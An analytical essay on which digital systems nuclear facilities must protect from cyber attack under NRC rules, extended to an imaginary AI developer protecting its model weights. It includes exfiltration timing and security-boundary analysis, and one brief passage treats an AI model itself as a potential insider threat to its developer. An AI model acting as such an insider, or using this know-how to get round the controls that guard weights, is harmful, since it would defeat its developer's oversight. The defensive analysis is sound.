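The staff's main reason was that plants change. A licensee might replace a mechanical valve control with a digital one, or connect two separate networks, and so create a vital asset where there was none. The NRC also wanted to approve each licensee's screening method before the licensee used it. Inspectors would then have an agreed standard for judging a claim that a site had no vital assets.

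The drawback is that licensees would have less reason to make their plants safer by design. Suppose the fabrication plant could spend $300,000 on non-digital shutoffs that would leave it with no vital assets. It would no longer have to pay to protect those assets, but it would still have to pay for the team, plan and reviews. McCree acknowledged that a licensee might therefore see little benefit in redesigning its facility.

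The staff had good reason to require a check on future changes, but that does not justify the entire program. The NRC could have approved the screening method and required a site with no vital assets to repeat the screening before any relevant change. The staff planned to use the comment period to look for ways to reduce the burden, and they might have arrived at something like this.

### What the staff expected it to cost

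The NRC estimated costs over 25 years for the eight facilities and for itself. The figures below are undiscounted, and the totals differ slightly from the sums of their parts because of rounding.

| | One-time cost | Annual cost | Total over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average facility | $550,000 | $152,000 | About $4.3 million |
| All eight facilities | $4.4 million | $1.2 million | $34.7 million |
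| NRC | $1.9 million | $123,000 | $5.0 million |
| Facilities and NRC together | $6.3 million | $1.3 million | $39.7 million |

The present value of the combined cost is $29.6 million at a discount rate of 3 percent and $21.9 million at 7 percent.

The dispute over sites with no vital assets mattered because a permanent program costs far more than a single analysis. Annual costs make up almost 90 percent of an average facility's total.

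The estimate per site is roughly half of what the NRC predicted for power plants in 2008, before adjusting for inflation. That prediction proved much too low. The fuel facility analysis is more careful. The staff estimated the cost of analyzing digital assets separately from the cost of the controls, examined the uncertainty in each figure, and revised the estimates after NEI presented its own view of the costs in October 2016. Even so, no fuel facility had tried the method, so nobody knew how many vital assets it would identify.

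The benefits were harder to estimate. The staff said they could not predict how often malicious attacks would occur, but still concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. A break-even calculation is one way to test that conclusion. If a serious criticality or chemical release would cause $500 million of harm in present value, the rule would break even by reducing the chance of one such event, across all eight sites over 25 years, by about 4 to 6 percentage points. It is unclear whether the rule would have done so. The required reduction would be smaller if the rule also prevented a theft of weapons-grade material, which could do far more damage.

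Only the rule's provisions on safety consequences needed a cost justification. The staff considered the security and safeguards provisions necessary for adequate protection, which exempted them from that requirement. In August 2017, an internal NRC committee that reviews new requirements endorsed the package but told the staff to make clear that the cost justification was based on numbers rather than qualitative arguments. The staff changed the wording, but the numbers remained as uncertain as before because the frequency of attacks was still unknown.

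### Withdrawn but not closed

The commissioners held the package for nearly eight years. Both review committees had supported publishing the proposed rule, yet in May 2025 the NRC's schedule still listed the staff as awaiting direction. The petition could explain part of the delay, but only until the agency denied it in 2021.

On July 9, 2025, NRC secretary Carrie Safford (2025) recorded in a *Staff Requirements* memorandum that the commissioners had approved the staff's request to withdraw the paper. The memorandum gives no reason. The commissioners asked the staff to recommend "a path forward on this proposed rule" as part of their work on two executive orders, on deregulation and NRC reform. The decision withdrew the 2017 proposal but left the rulemaking open.

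The rulemaking was still open on February 2, 2026, when the NRC's schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed it as a high priority. A new proposal is due to be submitted for approval on May 24, 2027, and published on November 24, 2027. The schedule gives no date for a final rule.

These dates are staff estimates and do not prove that anyone is working on the rule. The same schedule gives 2027 dates for a drug-testing rule that the NRC had already merged into another project. However, the schedule has footnotes for that merger and for rules that the NRC had chosen to discontinue, and it has no such footnote for the fuel facility rule. The rule is also not among the three rulemakings that the NRC (2026) ended in a notice of February 25, 2026.

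The cyber security part of the NRC's June 2026 security proposal covers only power reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on September 1, does not include the fuel cycle rule, but it mainly lists rules written in response to the order on NRC reform. The rule is therefore delayed and its future is uncertain, but the available record shows no decision to abandon it.

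The NRC was much clearer about byproduct materials, the radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and research. It had begun considering cyber requirements for these licensees under the same 2012 plan that covered fuel facilities, and formally ended that rulemaking in May 2018. The NRC's *Cyber Security for Byproduct Materials Licensees* describes thousands of licensees, from small industrial radiography businesses to universities and hospitals. States that have taken over licensing from the NRC regulate most of the licensees with the riskiest quantities. A single federal rule would have been hard to fit to such a varied group. The NRC might also have identified few vital assets at these licensees with the fuel facility method, because a locked room or a heavy container can often protect a radioactive source when a computer fails.

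Unless the NRC issues a new rule, fuel cycle facilities' cyber security duties will continue to come from the orders of 2002 and 2003, equivalent conditions in newer licenses and, for Category I sites, the design basis threat. None of these requires a licensee to identify which of its digital devices could cause a criticality, a chemical release or a theft.

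## Consequence-based scoping for new reactors

The NRC never issued its consequence-based rule for fuel facilities, but it has issued one for new reactors. That rule, Section 73.110, belongs to Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any design, which the NRC (2026) announced on March 25. Part 53 is optional and took effect on April 29, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. NRC staff published preliminary wording for the cyber section almost five years earlier, in *Staff Discussion of Part 73 Cyber Security* (2021).

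Section 73.54 suits large water-cooled reactors, which have broadly similar hazards. Some newer designs are much smaller or use a different coolant, and an attack on one might do far less harm. The NRC therefore wanted the amount of protection to depend on the harm an attack could cause at each plant. A Part 53 licensee can choose either Section 73.54 or the consequence-based rule.

### The two named consequences

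The text of section 73.110, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, names two consequences that a cyber attack must not cause:

1. harm to the safety, security and emergency preparedness functions by which digital assets prevent a release of radioactive fission products that would exceed the offsite dose limits in section 53.210; and
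2. harm to the security functions of digital assets that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements.

The licensee must analyze what attacks could do and identify the assets it has to protect against these two outcomes.

The first consequence has a numerical threshold. The comparable limit in the older licensing regulations is 25 rem to a person at the edge of the exclusion area during any two hours after a release begins. The exclusion area is the zone around the reactor that the licensee controls. The draft rule for fuel facilities also used 25 rem, but it counted doses to workers. Section 73.110 counts only doses off the site, so a device that could injure only workers does not meet the threshold.

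The second consequence has no dose threshold. What a plant must guard depends partly on the form, enrichment and quantity of its nuclear material, so a reactor that could never harm people nearby may still need alarms and locked doors to prevent theft.

The first consequence is worded awkwardly. It covers functions that "prevent" a large release, but emergency functions such as a telephone line to county officials don't prevent one. It also doesn't mention devices that play no part in preventing a release but could cause one if an attacker misused them. The NRC addresses both problems in Regulatory Guide 5.96, which includes emergency functions because they limit the harm after an attack, and has licensees look for accidents that an attacker could start. The fuel facility draft was clearer because it had a separate category for harms that an attack causes directly.

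### "High" and "reasonable" assurance

Section 73.54 requires "high assurance" that digital systems are adequately protected, while section 73.110 requires "reasonable assurance". Neither rule quantifies the assurance it requires. The difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because the NRC (2026), in *Modernizing Security Requirements*, describes the section 73.54 framework as already providing reasonable assurance. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also says that inspections under section 73.54 aim for "reasonable assurance".

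The phrase concerns how confident the NRC must be that the protection works. It also has little to do with scope, because the two consequences determine which systems need protection.

### The two rules compared

| Point of scope | Section 73.54 | Section 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Up to the design basis threat | The same |
| Safety | Systems associated with any safety-related or important-to-safety function | Systems associated with functions that keep offsite doses below the limit |
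| Security | Systems associated with any security function | Systems associated with functions the plant needs for its required physical security |
| Emergency preparedness | All such functions, including offsite communications | Only where a release could exceed the dose limit |
| Support equipment | A named category with its own test of adverse impact | Not named, but the NRC's guide includes systems that support a critical function |
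| Balance of plant | In scope since 2010 if it can affect reactivity | In scope only if an attack on it could cause one of the two consequences |
| Harm to data, access or operation | Describes the attacks to prevent | The same three harms, but only for systems the analysis has already identified |
| The scoping analysis | Stays at the site for inspectors to examine | Forms part of the cyber security plan |

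The last row could matter as much as the dose limit. Under section 73.54, licensees listed doubtful devices to avoid a later violation. Section 73.110 requires applicants to include the analysis in the plan they submit with their license application. If the NRC's reviewers accept the reasons for leaving a device out, the licensee has less to fear from an inspector who disagrees.

### From consequence to asset list

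Regulatory Guide 5.96, which the NRC issued in March 2026, describes one acceptable method. The analysis starts with the whole plant and moves down to individual devices, and the licensee can stop as soon as it shows that an attack cannot cause either consequence.

1. **The facility.** The team starts with the plant's existing accident and security analyses and adds cyber attacks to them. It considers events such as a loss of control over the chain reaction, a loss of coolant, a fire, or a turbine that breaks apart. It can count passive features, analog equipment and independent layers of protection. If an attack could still cause a named consequence, the designer either changes the design or goes on to the next level.
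2. **The functions.** The team examines how an attacker could reach each function in the scenario, whether by physical access, wired links, wireless links or portable media. It analyzes the supply chain separately. It then looks for ways to close these routes that need no action by staff or by a digital system, such as a one-way data link or a ban on wireless equipment.
3. **The systems.** For any scenario that remains open, the team identifies the functions an attacker would target and the systems that perform them, support them or could harm them. It then identifies the digital assets in those systems, works out detailed attack sequences and selects security controls.

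At the facility and function levels, the team assumes that an attacker who gains access succeeds immediately, so a designer cannot use an attack's technical difficulty as a reason to dismiss a scenario.

The licensee may also grade systems as most critical, least critical or noncritical. It must assess the most critical systems against the full catalog of controls but need not apply any controls to noncritical ones. A system can qualify as least critical if the plant has an alternate means of performing its function. Emergency systems can qualify as noncritical if the alternate means is independent, would survive the same attack, and appears in the emergency plan or a procedure the plan describes.

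A device can come off the list if it has no role in a critical function, does not need to share a network zone with a critical system, and cannot help an attacker reach one. This test is clearer than NEI's 15-minute test for the balance of plant, which has no step for checking connections.

The NRC illustrates the method with a gas-cooled reactor. A circulator, which works like a large fan, pushes helium through the core and on to a steam generator. If an attacker makes the steam temperature read too low, the controller speeds up the circulator to carry more heat out of the core, which cools the fuel. Cooler fuel raises reactivity, so the reactor's power rises even though no extra output is needed.

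The designer can limit how quickly the circulator changes speed, which gives operators or another system time to respond but does not stop the attack. The NRC therefore adds a requirement for a separate protective function, such as an automatic shutdown, and continues the example at the function level.

There the NRC considers a different accident, which begins with a chance helium leak, and checks four functions against the four routes. The shutdown controller sits in a locked compartment behind a one-way link and has no wireless connection, so the attacker cannot use it. The operators' control system is harder to close off because operators must have access to it and it needs two-way communication, so it goes on to the system level.

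Isolation therefore matters much more than it does at operating plants, where a standalone device stays on the list. Under the newer guide, closing every route can make the system-level analysis optional, although the licensee must maintain whatever keeps the routes closed. But the example covers only a running reactor. During an outage, technicians may open the locked compartment and connect their equipment, and the NRC expects a licensee to analyze those periods too.

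### A small reactor that stays below the limit

Suppose a company designs a gas-cooled reactor that produces 20 megawatts of heat. Its fuel particles have a ceramic coating that holds in most fission products, and decay heat escapes through the vessel walls without pumps. The offsite dose limit is 25 rem.

The ordinary accident analysis gives a worst offsite dose of 1 rem. The cyber team then assumes that an attacker simultaneously withdraws the control rods, runs the circulator at full speed and blocks the automatic shutdown. The dose rises to 4 rem, but it would be 40 rem without a mechanical stop that keeps the rods from leaving the core completely.

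The first consequence therefore cannot occur while the stop works. The table shows how both rules apply to the same six assets and to a digital gauge that technicians use to set the stop. The license is assumed to classify the protection system and the stop as important to safety.

| Asset | Section 73.54 | Section 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection processor | Yes, because it performs an important-to-safety function | No, because the dose stays at 4 rem even if an attacker controls it |
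| Feedwater controller | Yes, because it can force a shutdown and cut output to zero within 15 minutes | No, for the same reason |
| Turbine vibration monitor | No | No |
| Maintenance laptop | Yes, because it is a pathway to the processor | No, unless it also connects to a protected security system |
| Emergency fax machine | No, if it has a suitable backup | No, because no release could exceed the limit |
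| Badge-access server | Yes, because it performs a security function | Yes, if the plant relies on it for required physical security |
| Gauge for the mechanical stop | Yes, because a false reading could harm an important-to-safety function | Yes, because a false reading could make the 40-rem release possible |

The gauge is easy to overlook because the stop it serves is not digital. The NRC warns of a similar case in its guide, in which an attacker compromises a digital calibration system through its supplier and makes an analog safety system less effective. A plant that relies on passive or analog protection still has to protect the digital tools that could undermine that protection.

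Suppose the reactor has 16 devices for protection, eight for feedwater, six for emergency communication and 14 for doors and alarms. If all six emergency devices have suitable backups and are therefore left off, the section 73.54 list has 40 devices, including the laptop and the gauge. The section 73.110 list has 15, and 14 of those are for security.

The company could shorten the list further by changing the design. If it met its physical security requirements with mechanical locks and guards, and set the stop with a mechanical gauge, the list might have no digital assets left. The company would then have five main duties: analyze changes before making them, train its staff, manage cyber risks, review its plan and keep records. The plan would only need to document the analysis.

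This fixes a weakness in the fuel facility draft, which required a full cyber program even at a site with no vital assets. A facility must still analyze changes, because a new digital control could make the original conclusion wrong.

The dose limit has its own weaknesses. A calculated dose of 24 rem removes a system from scope while 26 rem keeps it in, although the uncertainty in the calculation may be larger than that difference. If one attack caused a 4-rem release at each of ten identical reactors on a site, a person nearby could receive 40 rem. The rule refers to "a postulated fission product release" and does not specify whether simultaneous releases count as one.

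Another gap is that the NRC does not expect the team to consider cyber attacks combined with physical tampering or explosives. The team need not analyze, for example, an intruder who removes the mechanical stop while an accomplice withdraws the rods. Guards and barriers would have to prevent that. The assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but it makes the cyber list depend on physical security that another part of the NRC's June 2026 proposal would relax.

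### The June 2026 proposal

The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, would let new applicants under the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, use section 73.110. Each applicant could choose the cyber rule that fits its design. The draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.96 would extend the consequence-based method to these applicants, using the equivalent dose limits in those two parts.

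Operating plants would stay under section 73.54. The draft guide refers to "applicants and holders" of licenses, which could suggest that existing plants might switch to section 73.110, but the NRC's notice offers the choice only to new applicants. The difference matters because a large reactor that adopted section 73.110 might drop much of its power-generating equipment from the list, more than NEI requested in its 2014 petition.

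The NRC would also revise Regulatory Guide 5.71 and cut about 19 percent of its security controls. It wants the guide to focus on safety and security instead of "general cybersecurity hygiene", and to let licensees count good practices they already follow. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the guide and NEI's template each contain 147 controls, so the cut would remove about 28, which the notice does not identify.

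This change would reduce the work for each listed asset but would not shorten the list. It would have little direct effect on operating plants, because all but one used NEI's template and would benefit only if NEI and the NRC made a similar change to that template. New plants could benefit sooner, since Regulatory Guide 5.96 accepts the same catalog of controls.

Inspectors are also starting to consider consequences when choosing which CDAs to inspect at operating plants, according to NRC slides describing new guidance. A low-consequence device may therefore stay on the list but receive less attention.

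### What the absence of cyber notices can prove

In November 2015, the NRC (2015) adopted a rule that required power plants to notify it of certain cyber attacks. The agency expected the notices to help it judge how reliable and effective the plants' cyber programs were. By June 2026, no licensee had made a notification under the rule. The NRC now proposes to end the separate notices and have licensees report cyber events through the general procedures for safety and security events.

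That is a reasonable case for simplifying the paperwork, but the record is not evidence that the equipment lists are too long.

Cyber notices are absent partly because, according to the NRC, licensees have used the general procedures instead of the cyber rule. Their absence therefore does not mean that no cyber events occurred, and the NRC's notice gives no count of events that licensees reported in other ways.

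Even if plants reported every event, considerable uncertainty about the event rate would remain. Fifty-five plants over ten years give 550 plant-years. If events occur independently at a constant rate, finding none in that time is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 3 ÷ 550, or one event per 183 plant-years. At that upper limit, the 55 plants together would have about one event every three years.

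The more basic problem is that the length of the list depends on what an attacker could do with each device. A plant might have had no successful attacks because its protections worked, because nobody capable tried, or because most of its listed devices were unimportant. Only the last reason would support a shorter list, and the reporting record does not show which one applies.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General counted 339 performance deficiencies, involving 73 different controls, between January 2022 and September 2025. These findings show that plants had trouble applying controls, which some licensees blamed on unclear guidance and inconsistent inspectors, but they do not show whether the affected devices belonged on the list. A better test would be to take a random sample of listed devices, assume an attacker controls each one, and work out how many could harm a protected function.

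### The NRC's reasons and the critics' case

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. It directs the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh said in the announcement of the proposal (NRC, 2026) the existing regulations reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

The NRC's more specific reasons for the cyber changes are operating experience and the variety of new designs. The variety of designs is a good argument for section 73.110, because a list that makes sense for a large water-cooled reactor may be excessive for one that cannot cause a large release. Neither the order nor the projected savings determine which burdens are unnecessary. The NRC estimates savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, but those figures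 cover the whole package, including drug testing and physical security.

The main published criticism concerns physical security. In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman accused the NRC of weakening protection to save reactor owners money. He objected that plants could replace their armed responders with local police and would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The statement contains no objection to the choice of cyber rule, the shorter catalog of controls or the end of separate cyber notices.

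Lyman's objection to the release threshold nevertheless bears on cyber scope. At present, guards must prevent significant core damage. The NRC would instead require them to prevent a release above the offsite dose limits, the same kind of threshold that section 73.110 uses. Anyone who considers those limits too high for a physical attack has reason to object to them for a cyber attack too.

The change could also affect cyber programs at operating plants, even though section 73.54 would keep its list of functions. The NRC would redefine target sets to match the new objective, and NEI's guidance grades any digital asset that can affect a target set as direct. If the target sets became smaller, a maintenance laptop might move to a lower grade even though the laptop and its connections hadn't changed.

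Lyman welcomed one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against theft for certain fuels, including the more highly enriched uranium that many small experimental reactors need. Under section 73.110, a plant that used digital alarms or material accounting to meet these stricter requirements could have to protect more digital systems.

The public comment period closed on July 27, 2026. The NRC proposed that the final rule take effect 30 days after publication and that licensees comply within 180 days of publication. If the agency publishes the rule on January 11, 2027, the date in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timeline, it will take effect on February 10 and licensees will have until July 10 to comply.

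## Deciding which systems at an AI developer to protect along with the model weights

A company that trains advanced AI models has a scoping problem much like a nuclear plant's. The company's most sensitive asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Many systems store the weights, use them or control access to them, and the developer has to decide which of those systems need the same protection as the weights.

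The NRC has no authority over AI developers, and none of the AI security documents described below adopts the NRC's tests for which systems must be protected. Applying those tests to an AI developer is therefore a thought experiment. The ten-system inventory is imaginary, and the results do not describe any company's practice.

Nuclear regulation has had a more general influence on proposals for AI security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes, including the NRC's and NERC's, in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They argue that AI developers, like nuclear and chemical companies, may spend too little on preventing a disaster whose costs would fall mainly on the public. In one of their proposed regimes, a federal regulator would review developers' security plans and inspect their sites, with the strictest requirements for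 models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold doesn't determine which of a developer's systems need the most protection. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also draws on civilian nuclear power, but for reporting AI incidents.

### What current documents cover

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report covers only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights, not sabotage or the secrecy of training data, source code and the model's architecture. RAND chose the weights partly because they are easier to defend. The files are very large and few people need to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture without copying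 any files.

The systems that need protection extend well beyond the weight files. RAND considers five settings: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and deployments in which another organization runs the model. Its measures also cover staff logins, office networks and software suppliers. At SL3, the developer secures the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. RAND is concerned that attackers could use them to gain access, and it cites the breach of the retailer Target, whose attackers got into the network through the heating and cooling system.

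RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) builds on this work by applying a similar framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a developer that wants to protect them will find it hard to leave any chat server or laptop off its list of systems to protect.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into a standard for data centers. The first revision has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead. The standard puts systems with direct access to the weights in separate enclaves inside a larger protected network used for other research. Protection is therefore graded, with the strictest controls closest to the weights.

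The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. According to the security association ASIS International, these providers must protect both their models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. ALLAI's analysis of the code (2025) lists protection against unauthorized network access, insider threats and theft of unreleased model parameters, which include the weights. The measures depend on a "Security Goal" in which the provider specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. A nuclear licensee cannot choose these attackers, because the NRC specifies them in the design basis threat.

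The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption, like the computing threshold, only determines which models are covered, so the provider must still decide which systems to protect.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been unusually specific about which attackers its security standard excludes. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out a standard called ASL-3, which covered criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and some insiders, but not state programs that specifically target the company. A revision that month also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whereas the policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

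The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The standard therefore excludes a fairly small group of people if "systems" means only the servers that run the model, but a much larger group if it also includes everything that manages those servers.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 (February 2026) still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. Other companies use different criteria. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of security standards.

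### Ten systems at an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer has one model that customers can use online but cannot download. Its weights take up 2 terabytes. The company sets up its systems as follows:

- Weight storage and backups hold only encrypted copies.
- The training cluster and the inference servers, which run the model for customers, decrypt the weights in memory.
- The key management system releases keys to approved servers. Before a person can use a key or log in to those servers, it also checks hardware tokens from two employees.
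- The identity provider handles all other staff logins.
- The code build system turns reviewed code into the software that the servers run.
- Monitoring watches outgoing traffic and cuts off suspicious transfers.
- Staff laptops hold no weights.
- The public website runs on an unrelated host with separate logins.

The broadest nuclear test covers any system associated with a protected function, which here is keeping the weights secret. Seven of the ten systems clearly qualify because they store, process or guard the weights. The build system and the laptops are arguable because neither handles the weights directly. A cautious company that expected an audit would probably list both.

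The attack pathway test includes nine systems, leaving out only the website. RAND's examples show why the less obvious ones qualify. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer. Attackers reached Okta, an identity provider, through one of its vendors and gained access to 366 companies. As with the NRC's 2010 questions, the test has no natural stopping point, because each system can be reached through others. The laptops get updates from a server, and that server's administrator uses another laptop that would also qualify.

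The third test, adapted from the draft rule for fuel facilities, is based on one consequence, that an outsider obtains a copy of the weights that they can run. A system stays on the list if compromising it would either cause this or disable a function needed to prevent it, and if nothing else would stop the theft.

| System | Associated with keeping the weights secret? | Pathway to the weights? | Named consequence with no alternate means? |
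|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Yes | Yes | No, because a thief would also need the keys |
| Training cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it decrypts the weights |
| Inference servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Key management | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the encrypted copies depend on it |
| Identity provider | Yes | Yes | No, because the check of two tokens remains |
| Code build system | Open to argument | Yes | Yes, because its software runs where the weights are decrypted |
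| Backups | Yes | Yes | No, because a thief would also need the keys |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes, because nothing else would cut off a transfer |
| Staff laptops | Open to argument | Yes | No, because one laptop cannot approve access or a code change |
| Public website | No | No | No |
| Systems listed | 7 to 9 | 9 | 5 |

The build system is the best example of why association with the weights is a poor test for which systems to protect. Someone who read "associated" narrowly would leave the build system out, but an attacker who controlled it could put malicious software on every server that decrypts the weights. Code review would not catch this, because reviewers see the code before the build system changes it.

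Key management and weight storage have the same circular relationship as the two gauges on the fabrication plant's tank. The keys and the weight files are useless without each other, so a literal reader could take both off the list. The keys stay in the table because they are smaller and easier to isolate.

Even so, a developer should be suspicious of a list of protected systems that omits weight storage. Unlike a storeroom guard, who only has to stop an intruder who is there, encryption has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing, because a thief can keep the encrypted files and wait for a key to leak. Storage and backups should therefore stay on the list.

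The case for excluding the laptops is also fragile, because one malicious update could compromise all of them at once, including those of engineers who review each other's code. It assumes that the laptops hold no weights, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. At such a company, the laptops would be on all three lists. RAND treats keeping the weights in a limited number of monitored locations as a prerequisite for many other controls, so a developer has to find every copy before applying any of these tests.

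RAND asks for more than the single alternative in the fuel facility draft: two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. For weights, the third test is better suited to deciding which systems get the strictest controls than to removing the others from scope. An SL5 contributor posting on a forum as luiscosio describes a similar approach, in which a lab labels each asset by sensitivity and sets the asset's controls based on that label.

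### A copied file cannot be recovered

If an AI developer applied NEI's detect-and-compensate test, it would have to detect the theft and respond before the thief had a complete copy of the weights. After that, it could not compensate the way a nuclear plant can when it sets up portable fans in an overheating room.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying even terabytes of weights is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. At 1 gigabyte per second, a thief could copy the imaginary developer's 2 terabytes in 33 minutes. If a separate device limited all outgoing traffic to 5 megabytes per second, the transfer would take 4.6 days, and monitoring would have a realistic chance of stopping it. At the same limit, a compressed version a quarter of the size would take only 28 hours.

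Such a limit makes the detection test meaningful again, and the device that enforces it belongs on the list. Anthropic included limits on outgoing bandwidth in its ASL-3 measures in May 2025. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Bandwidth limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

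For model weights, theft is a closer nuclear parallel than an accident. The fuel facility draft covered the theft of weapons-grade material and the loss of classified information, and losing classified information is the better match. Stolen uranium leaves a shortage in the plant's accounts, and the police may recover it. When someone copies weights, the original stays in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft, and recovering one copy does not rule out others.

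Security planners have largely treated weights this way. RAND's SL5 calls for the same level of protection as Top Secret information. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares advanced AI labs to "private nuclear facilities" and objects to a strategy of catching spies once they are inside. The article is right to put prevention first, but monitoring should still be on the list of protected systems if it can interrupt a transfer.

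Each extra copy of the weights also gives a thief another target, so redundancy adds risk here, whereas a second cooling pump makes a reactor safer. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defense.

Backups become useful again if the developer is also worried about sabotage. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap include preventing sabotage and manipulation of the company's models as well as theft. A clean backup is an alternate means when the harm is sabotage, because the company can restore the model from it. The list would also need an eleventh system, the training data store, since an attacker who altered the data could change a future model without touching the current weights. A developer therefore has to decide which harms it wants to prevent before it can apply any of the tests.

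Those harms are hard to measure. A reactor designer can compare a calculated dose with 25 rem, but the damage from stolen weights depends on what the model can do, who has it and what they want, and none of the thresholds above measures that damage. A developer can use the thresholds to determine whether a model is dangerous enough to protect. If it is, every complete copy matters equally, and none is comparable to a radiation release small enough to fall below the limit.

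### Reviewing changes as they happen

An AI developer's list of systems to protect may be wrong within a month, because the developer can change the software on its servers several times a day, add a new cluster within weeks and give a new internal tool access to a model in an afternoon. A nuclear plant, by contrast, may wait for a refueling outage to replace an important controller.

Suppose the imaginary developer makes 200 infrastructure changes a week, and one in 100 creates a new route to the weights. That adds two routes a week, or about 100 between annual reviews. The company would do better to check every change for a new copy of the weights, a new system with permission to use a key, or a new connection into the network that holds the weights. If it finds any of these, it should reconsider which systems to protect before the change takes effect.

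Software makes this easier than at a plant, where the team has to trace cables on foot. Anthropic planned in October 2024 to require engineers to define new production infrastructure in code and the security team to review infrastructure changes. A program can search such definitions for new connections. It will miss anything someone sets up by hand, so the developer still needs to compare the definitions with what is running.

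The standards also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, ending with version 3.4. Many of the revisions were minor, but an auditor would have to establish which version applied when the company made a scoping decision.

AI models can become insiders because developers use them to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes model weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. A developer that gives an AI agent permission to change the build system should treat that permission like an employee's and list the system that grants it among those to protect.

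### Cloud providers and hosting partners

Many developers run their models in data centers owned by other companies. The cloud provider owns the building and machines and employs the technicians, while the developer usually controls the software and the keys. Neither company is clearly responsible for controlling a technician's access to a server that holds decrypted weights. Similarly, the balance of plant at nuclear facilities was nearly left outside both the NRC's and FERC's rules.

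Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights against corporate espionage teams. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that this had to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers host Claude. He wrote that such a team, with an executive's approval, could get physical access to the machines and probably extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

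Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections applied in all of the company's cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, because the exclusion of sophisticated insiders could cover people at partner companies.

Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights. He had thought the exclusion covered only people with that authorization, and was not sure why the policy referred instead to systems that process weights.

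Habryka considered theft unlikely, putting the chance that one of the three companies would attempt it within a year at roughly 6 percent. The exchange shows that the policy's wording left two informed readers with very different ideas of who was in scope, much as the phrase "associated with" did at nuclear plants. It does not establish that Anthropic's protections were inadequate.

Government approval of a cloud service does not necessarily cover every system that needs protection. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can use some advanced models through approved cloud services, which lets developers avoid applying the full set of controls to their internal development systems. The approved service may be well protected while the training cluster that produced the same weights is outside the approval. The EU code covers providers' physical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether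 that includes servers they rent.

AI developers could adopt a default rule, as FERC did in 2009. The developer would be responsible for every machine that holds usable weights, wherever it is, unless a contract assigns a specific control to the host and the developer can verify that control. The contract would need to cover maintenance staff, replacement disks, the host's login system and any copies the host makes automatically. A developer may have little power to demand these terms from a much larger cloud company, but it can decide not to send the weights there.

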